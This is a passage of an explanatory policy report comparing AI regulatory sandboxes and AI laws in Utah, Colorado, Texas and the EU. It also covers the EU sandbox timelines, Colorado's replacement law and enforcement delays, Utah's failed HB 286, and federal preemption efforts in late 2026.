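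The same amendments postponed the Act's duties for many high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. The trade association European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus* gives the dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have only four months to help developers of stand-alone systems before the duties begin.

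Spain is well ahead of most of the EU in setting up an AI sandbox. It began piloting one in 2022, according to IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), a guide from an association of privacy professionals. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and by December the Spanish regulator had published compliance guidelines based on the experience, Marcelin reports. Utah's pilots have so far influenced proposed legislation more than they have influenced general guidance for companies.

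EU countries have been slow to set up sandboxes. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count in which five countries were setting them up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. The Regulatory Review found that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026. *Unlocking Innovation AI Regulatory Sandboxes Across the EU* lists Denmark's as operational too, so the total may depend on which programs count as sandboxes under the AI Act. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has a pilot project that simulates a sandbox, according to its *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

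Marcelin warns that in a system of national sandboxes, regulators will have unequal resources and companies may pick the least demanding country. American companies could similarly choose among states if more of them opened sandboxes, but a Utah waiver applies only to Utah's rules. Small European companies can join for free, yet critics doubt that they have the legal staff to handle the application and supervision.

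### One product under three sets of rules

Suppose a company has built an AI that renews patients' existing prescriptions without asking a doctor first.

In Utah, the company would probably negotiate a contract like Doctronic's, with a list of permitted drugs and physician review that loosens over time. Patients could still sue, and the company would have to renegotiate the contract to let the AI change doses as well.

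In Texas, the company would apply to DIR, which would decide which other agencies had to approve the test, probably including the Texas Medical Board. If they all agreed, the AI could renew prescriptions without a license for up to three years, and the law would not require a list of permitted drugs or a period of full review by doctors. Only the program participant is protected from enforcement, so a pharmacist who filled the AI's prescriptions, or a doctor who allowed them to be issued under their name, would have no express protection. Doctronic's contract directly addresses the doctor's position.

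The federal bar on AI prescribing, which regulators have so far not enforced against Utah's pilot, could also be a bigger problem in Texas. Under TRAIGA, breaking any federal law is a ground for recommending a company's removal. The Medical Board could therefore have a reason to seek the product's removal as soon as it launched, even if no patient had been harmed.

In the EU, the company would apply to a national sandbox, if its country had one. Draft rules from December 2025 would admit only systems that are not yet on the market. The regulator would help the company work out which of the AI Act's duties applied, test the system under an agreed plan, and document the results. The company would avoid fines for honest mistakes but would have to compensate patients it harmed. Joining the sandbox would not authorize the AI to prescribe. Where national law reserves prescribing for doctors, a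 doctor would still have to approve each renewal during and after the test.

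## Is Utah's approach a lighter alternative to Colorado's, and can states still choose it?

Utah requires less of companies that use AI than Colorado's 2024 law would have, and no federal law stops other states from creating a sandbox like Utah's. But the two states were mostly addressing different problems. Colorado wanted to prevent AI from discriminating against people seeking jobs, loans or housing, while Utah wanted to let companies test products that existing rules would block. Colorado replaced its law with a much narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect, so many comparisons with Utah are out of date.

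### What the laws require

The Colorado AI Act covered high-risk AI systems, which help make "consequential decisions" about people. It required companies to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or results that disadvantage people because of traits such as race, age or disability. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026) reports that companies using these systems also had to run risk management programs and conduct extensive risk assessments. According to the law firm Cooley, the law also required disclosures to consumers and reports to the state's attorney general. A bank using AI to screen borrowers, for example, would have had to look for bias before anyone complained.

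Utah's SB 149 sets no comparable standard for how well or fairly an AI system performs. Under the law, a company cannot escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI, and some businesses must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. Two 2025 bills, SB 226 and SB 332, narrowed the disclosure requirement. A business now generally has to disclose its use of AI only if a customer clearly asks, or if the interaction is "high-risk" because it involves sensitive data and consequential advice. The amendments also excluded technology that does not simulate human communication. Cooley found in April 2026 that Utah had done little to enforce the law.

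TRAIGA, the Texas law, takes a third approach. Its prohibitions on companies mostly depend on intent, and under the law, worse results for a protected group do not by themselves prove an intent to discriminate.

### How Colorado's law shrank

Colorado's law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, in an August 2025 special session, after complaints, particularly from the technology industry, that it was too broad and hard to follow. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14.

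Colorado's new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. The covered fields remain broad. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. The law does not exempt small companies or nonprofits.

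A company must give notice that it uses such technology, and a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role in plain language. The person can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review. Developers must give the companies using their systems documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

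Suppose an employer's AI résumé screener ranks older applicants lower by accident, and the employer rejects one of them. The laws would treat the case very differently:

| Law | Effect on the rejected applicant's case | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | The employer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the bias | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The applicant gets an explanation and can ask for a human review | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
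| Utah's SB 149, as amended | None, because the applicant never communicates with the screener | In force until July 1, 2027 |
| TRAIGA | None, because the employer did not intend to discriminate | In force |

Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies in all three states, but people who don't know that an AI ranked their application will struggle to challenge the result. Even Colorado's weaker law helps with this problem in a way that Utah's does not.

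Businesses still dispute the details of Colorado's rules. The state's attorney general published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The draft presumes that an AI output materially influenced a decision if a person reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is fair, but the draft lets companies rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Without any presumption, a company could avoid the law by having an employee approve every AI recommendation.

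The Chamber also wants at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Technology and banking groups have raised similar concerns about the short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

Enforcement in Colorado will probably start late. On April 27, the federal court hearing xAI's lawsuit barred the attorney general from enforcing the Colorado AI Act or opening investigations under it. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. The order lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, and VanDruff and colleagues say xAI will not file that request until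 28 days after the attorney general finishes the rules. Enforcement therefore cannot start until at least six weeks after the final rules, which Crenshaw expected only shortly before January 1.

Commentators disagree about whether Colorado retreated from regulating AI. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, complained that the law removes "many important safety and testing requirements," as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On discrimination, "retreat" is the better description. The new law covers many of the same decisions, but companies no longer have to look for bias themselves, and much now depends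 on rejected applicants asking questions.

Other states have also moved away from Colorado's original model. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination. The idea still has support in New York, where the Senate passed a similar bill this year that would require independent audits of high-risk systems, and sent it to the Assembly in June, according to Engine.

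### The case for a lighter touch

ALEC draws the bluntest contrast, praising Utah for easing regulatory burdens instead of "attempting to regulate 'algorithmic bias'" or burying new companies in red tape. It also liked that Utah makes the people who use AI responsible for disclosure, not the original developer of a multi-purpose model. That choice makes sense because the developer of a general chatbot cannot foresee every business that will use it.

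Utah's own case is more moderate. Governor Spencer Cox and Margaret Busse, who heads the department that contains the Office, made it in a June 2025 essay, *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that premature or overly broad rules could choke off useful products, but they also blamed early inaction on social media for lasting harm, including to young people's mental health. They wanted the state to study how people use AI, consult widely and then pass targeted laws, as it did with HB 452 on mental health chatbots. They hoped other states and federal agencies would consider the same model.

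The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* similarly describes Utah's model as "lighter-touch" and "institution-first", because the state built an office to learn about AI before imposing broad duties on companies. This approach leaves Utah free to tighten its rules later.

Utah's approach is lighter than Colorado's for the many companies that never apply to its sandbox. The description fits participants less well, because they must complete a long application and report frequently. Colorado's new law requires nothing comparable, but it also doesn't offer companies permission to practice medicine without a license.

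### What a sandbox cannot do

A sandbox can only relax rules that already exist. Utah has detailed rules on who may prescribe drugs, so a company like Doctronic has good reason to seek an agreement. The state has no law like Colorado's on AI in hiring, so a company selling résumé-screening software has little to ask the Office to waive. Utah's health and wellness agreements therefore provide no evidence about discrimination in hiring or lending.

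States can combine the two approaches. A legislature could require companies to check hiring software for bias and also let the state medical board relax its rules for an AI pilot. Texas already combines prohibitions with a sandbox, at least on paper. The choice between Utah and Colorado matters most to a legislator deciding whether to regulate AI decisions now or study them first. Studying first may produce better rules, but people can lose jobs or loans because of biased systems in the meantime.

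Utah has moved away from simply promoting AI. In 2024, the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* listed "encourage development of artificial intelligence technologies in the state" as one of the Learning Laboratory's purposes. HB 320 changed the goal to "responsible deployment" in May 2026. ALEC had specifically praised the words "encourage development", so states that rely on its account will get an outdated picture of Utah's aims. The change is modest in practice, since a statement of purpose imposes no duty on companies.

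Some supporters of the sandbox also criticize it. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts company-by-company waivers for pilots, but it worries about favoritism and scale, so it proposes that sandboxes gradually replace them with waivers based on performance benchmarks. Any company whose product met the published standard could then qualify, and legislators could use the benchmarks to write permanent rules.

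This would make the process fairer to smaller companies that lack contacts in the Office. Choosing the benchmark is the hard part, as the foundation acknowledges. Utah requires 95% agreement between the AI and physicians in its October 2026 pilots, which could be a starting point. But agreement is an incomplete measure of safety, because the AI and the physicians could make the same mistakes, and the cases where they disagree could include the most dangerous ones.

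Faster, benchmark-based approval would also give the state fewer chances to set conditions for each product. This would make it harder to settle safety disputes like the one between the state and its Medical Licensing Board over Doctronic.

### The White House and Utah's "unfixable" bill

Not all Utah lawmakers saw the sandbox as a substitute for regulation. In 2026, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* describes a two-track approach, with strict accountability for the biggest AI developers and the Learning Laboratory for smaller local businesses.

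HB 286 applied to developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. The heaviest duties fell on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that these developers would have had to:

- publish a safety plan;
- publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach;
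- report safety incidents to the Office within 15 days.

The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, and KSL reported that the maximum fine would have been $3 million. It would also have given the Office the new role of receiving safety reports from some of the world's largest AI developers, whether or not they wanted relief from any rule.

HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, who had sponsored SB 149, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate before the session ended on March 6.

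The letter probably contributed to that outcome, but the Senate may have had its own doubts. The Senate also rejected HB 438, a bill on companion chatbot safety, by three votes after the House had passed it 68–1. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote and is now a senator-elect, so he could try again in 2027.

### What federal pressure has changed

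The letter to Utah was part of a wider campaign. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Brennen notes that it listed child safety and data centers among the subjects federal law should leave to states.

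On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Cooley, its framework would override state laws that regulate AI development, unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalize developers for what other people do with their products. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had earlier argued the same about the president.

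None of these measures is a statute, and states have kept legislating. Brennen counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Federal pressure may explain part of that drop, but Brennen found no clear pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at stake. Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that legislators had moved from wide-ranging bills to more targeted ones. Fourteen of the 2026 laws in Brennen's count deal with companion chatbots. Most states are therefore following neither Colorado's original law nor Utah's sandbox.

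A state that wants a sandbox like Utah's faces little federal risk. The executive order targets burdensome AI laws, while a sandbox relaxes rules, and the March framework supports sandboxes. Even under a broad federal ban on state AI laws, a sandbox would still be useful, because the rules Utah waives are mostly professional licensing rules that predate modern AI and apply to everyone.

Utah Governor Cox now wants stronger federal rules. In an open letter on September 14, 2026, he asked Congress to require reports of safety incidents, protect employees who raise concerns and arrange independent evaluations of the most advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He did not call for a moratorium. The first two requests resemble duties in HB 286 and go beyond the 2025 essay, which praised the Office for "steering clear of mandates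 on how AI systems are created and developed".

Huntsman (2026), in *Governor Cox Calls On AI Framework*, reported that Cox wanted his framework to be a "national floor" that would let states go further. Trump said the same day that the country already had sufficient guardrails. But other Republican governors joined Democrats in asking for federal guardrails, according to Gehrke (2026) in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*.

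Congress has not yet passed a preemption law. A House draft from June would have frozen some state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the freeze. The leading House bill is now the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and enforce laws that apply generally.

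That version would leave Utah's sandbox and disclosure duties largely untouched, along with most of what Colorado now requires of companies that use AI. Colorado's documentation rules for developers could be more vulnerable, depending on how courts read "risk transparency". The bill would block most of HB 286 but not its child protection plan.

On November 19, Trahan proposed a different approach called "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state protections but leave stronger ones in place. Fiefia could then revive HB 286 if its duties were stricter than the federal ones. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the prospects for Trahan's version there, but it would still need to pass the Senate and get the president's signature.
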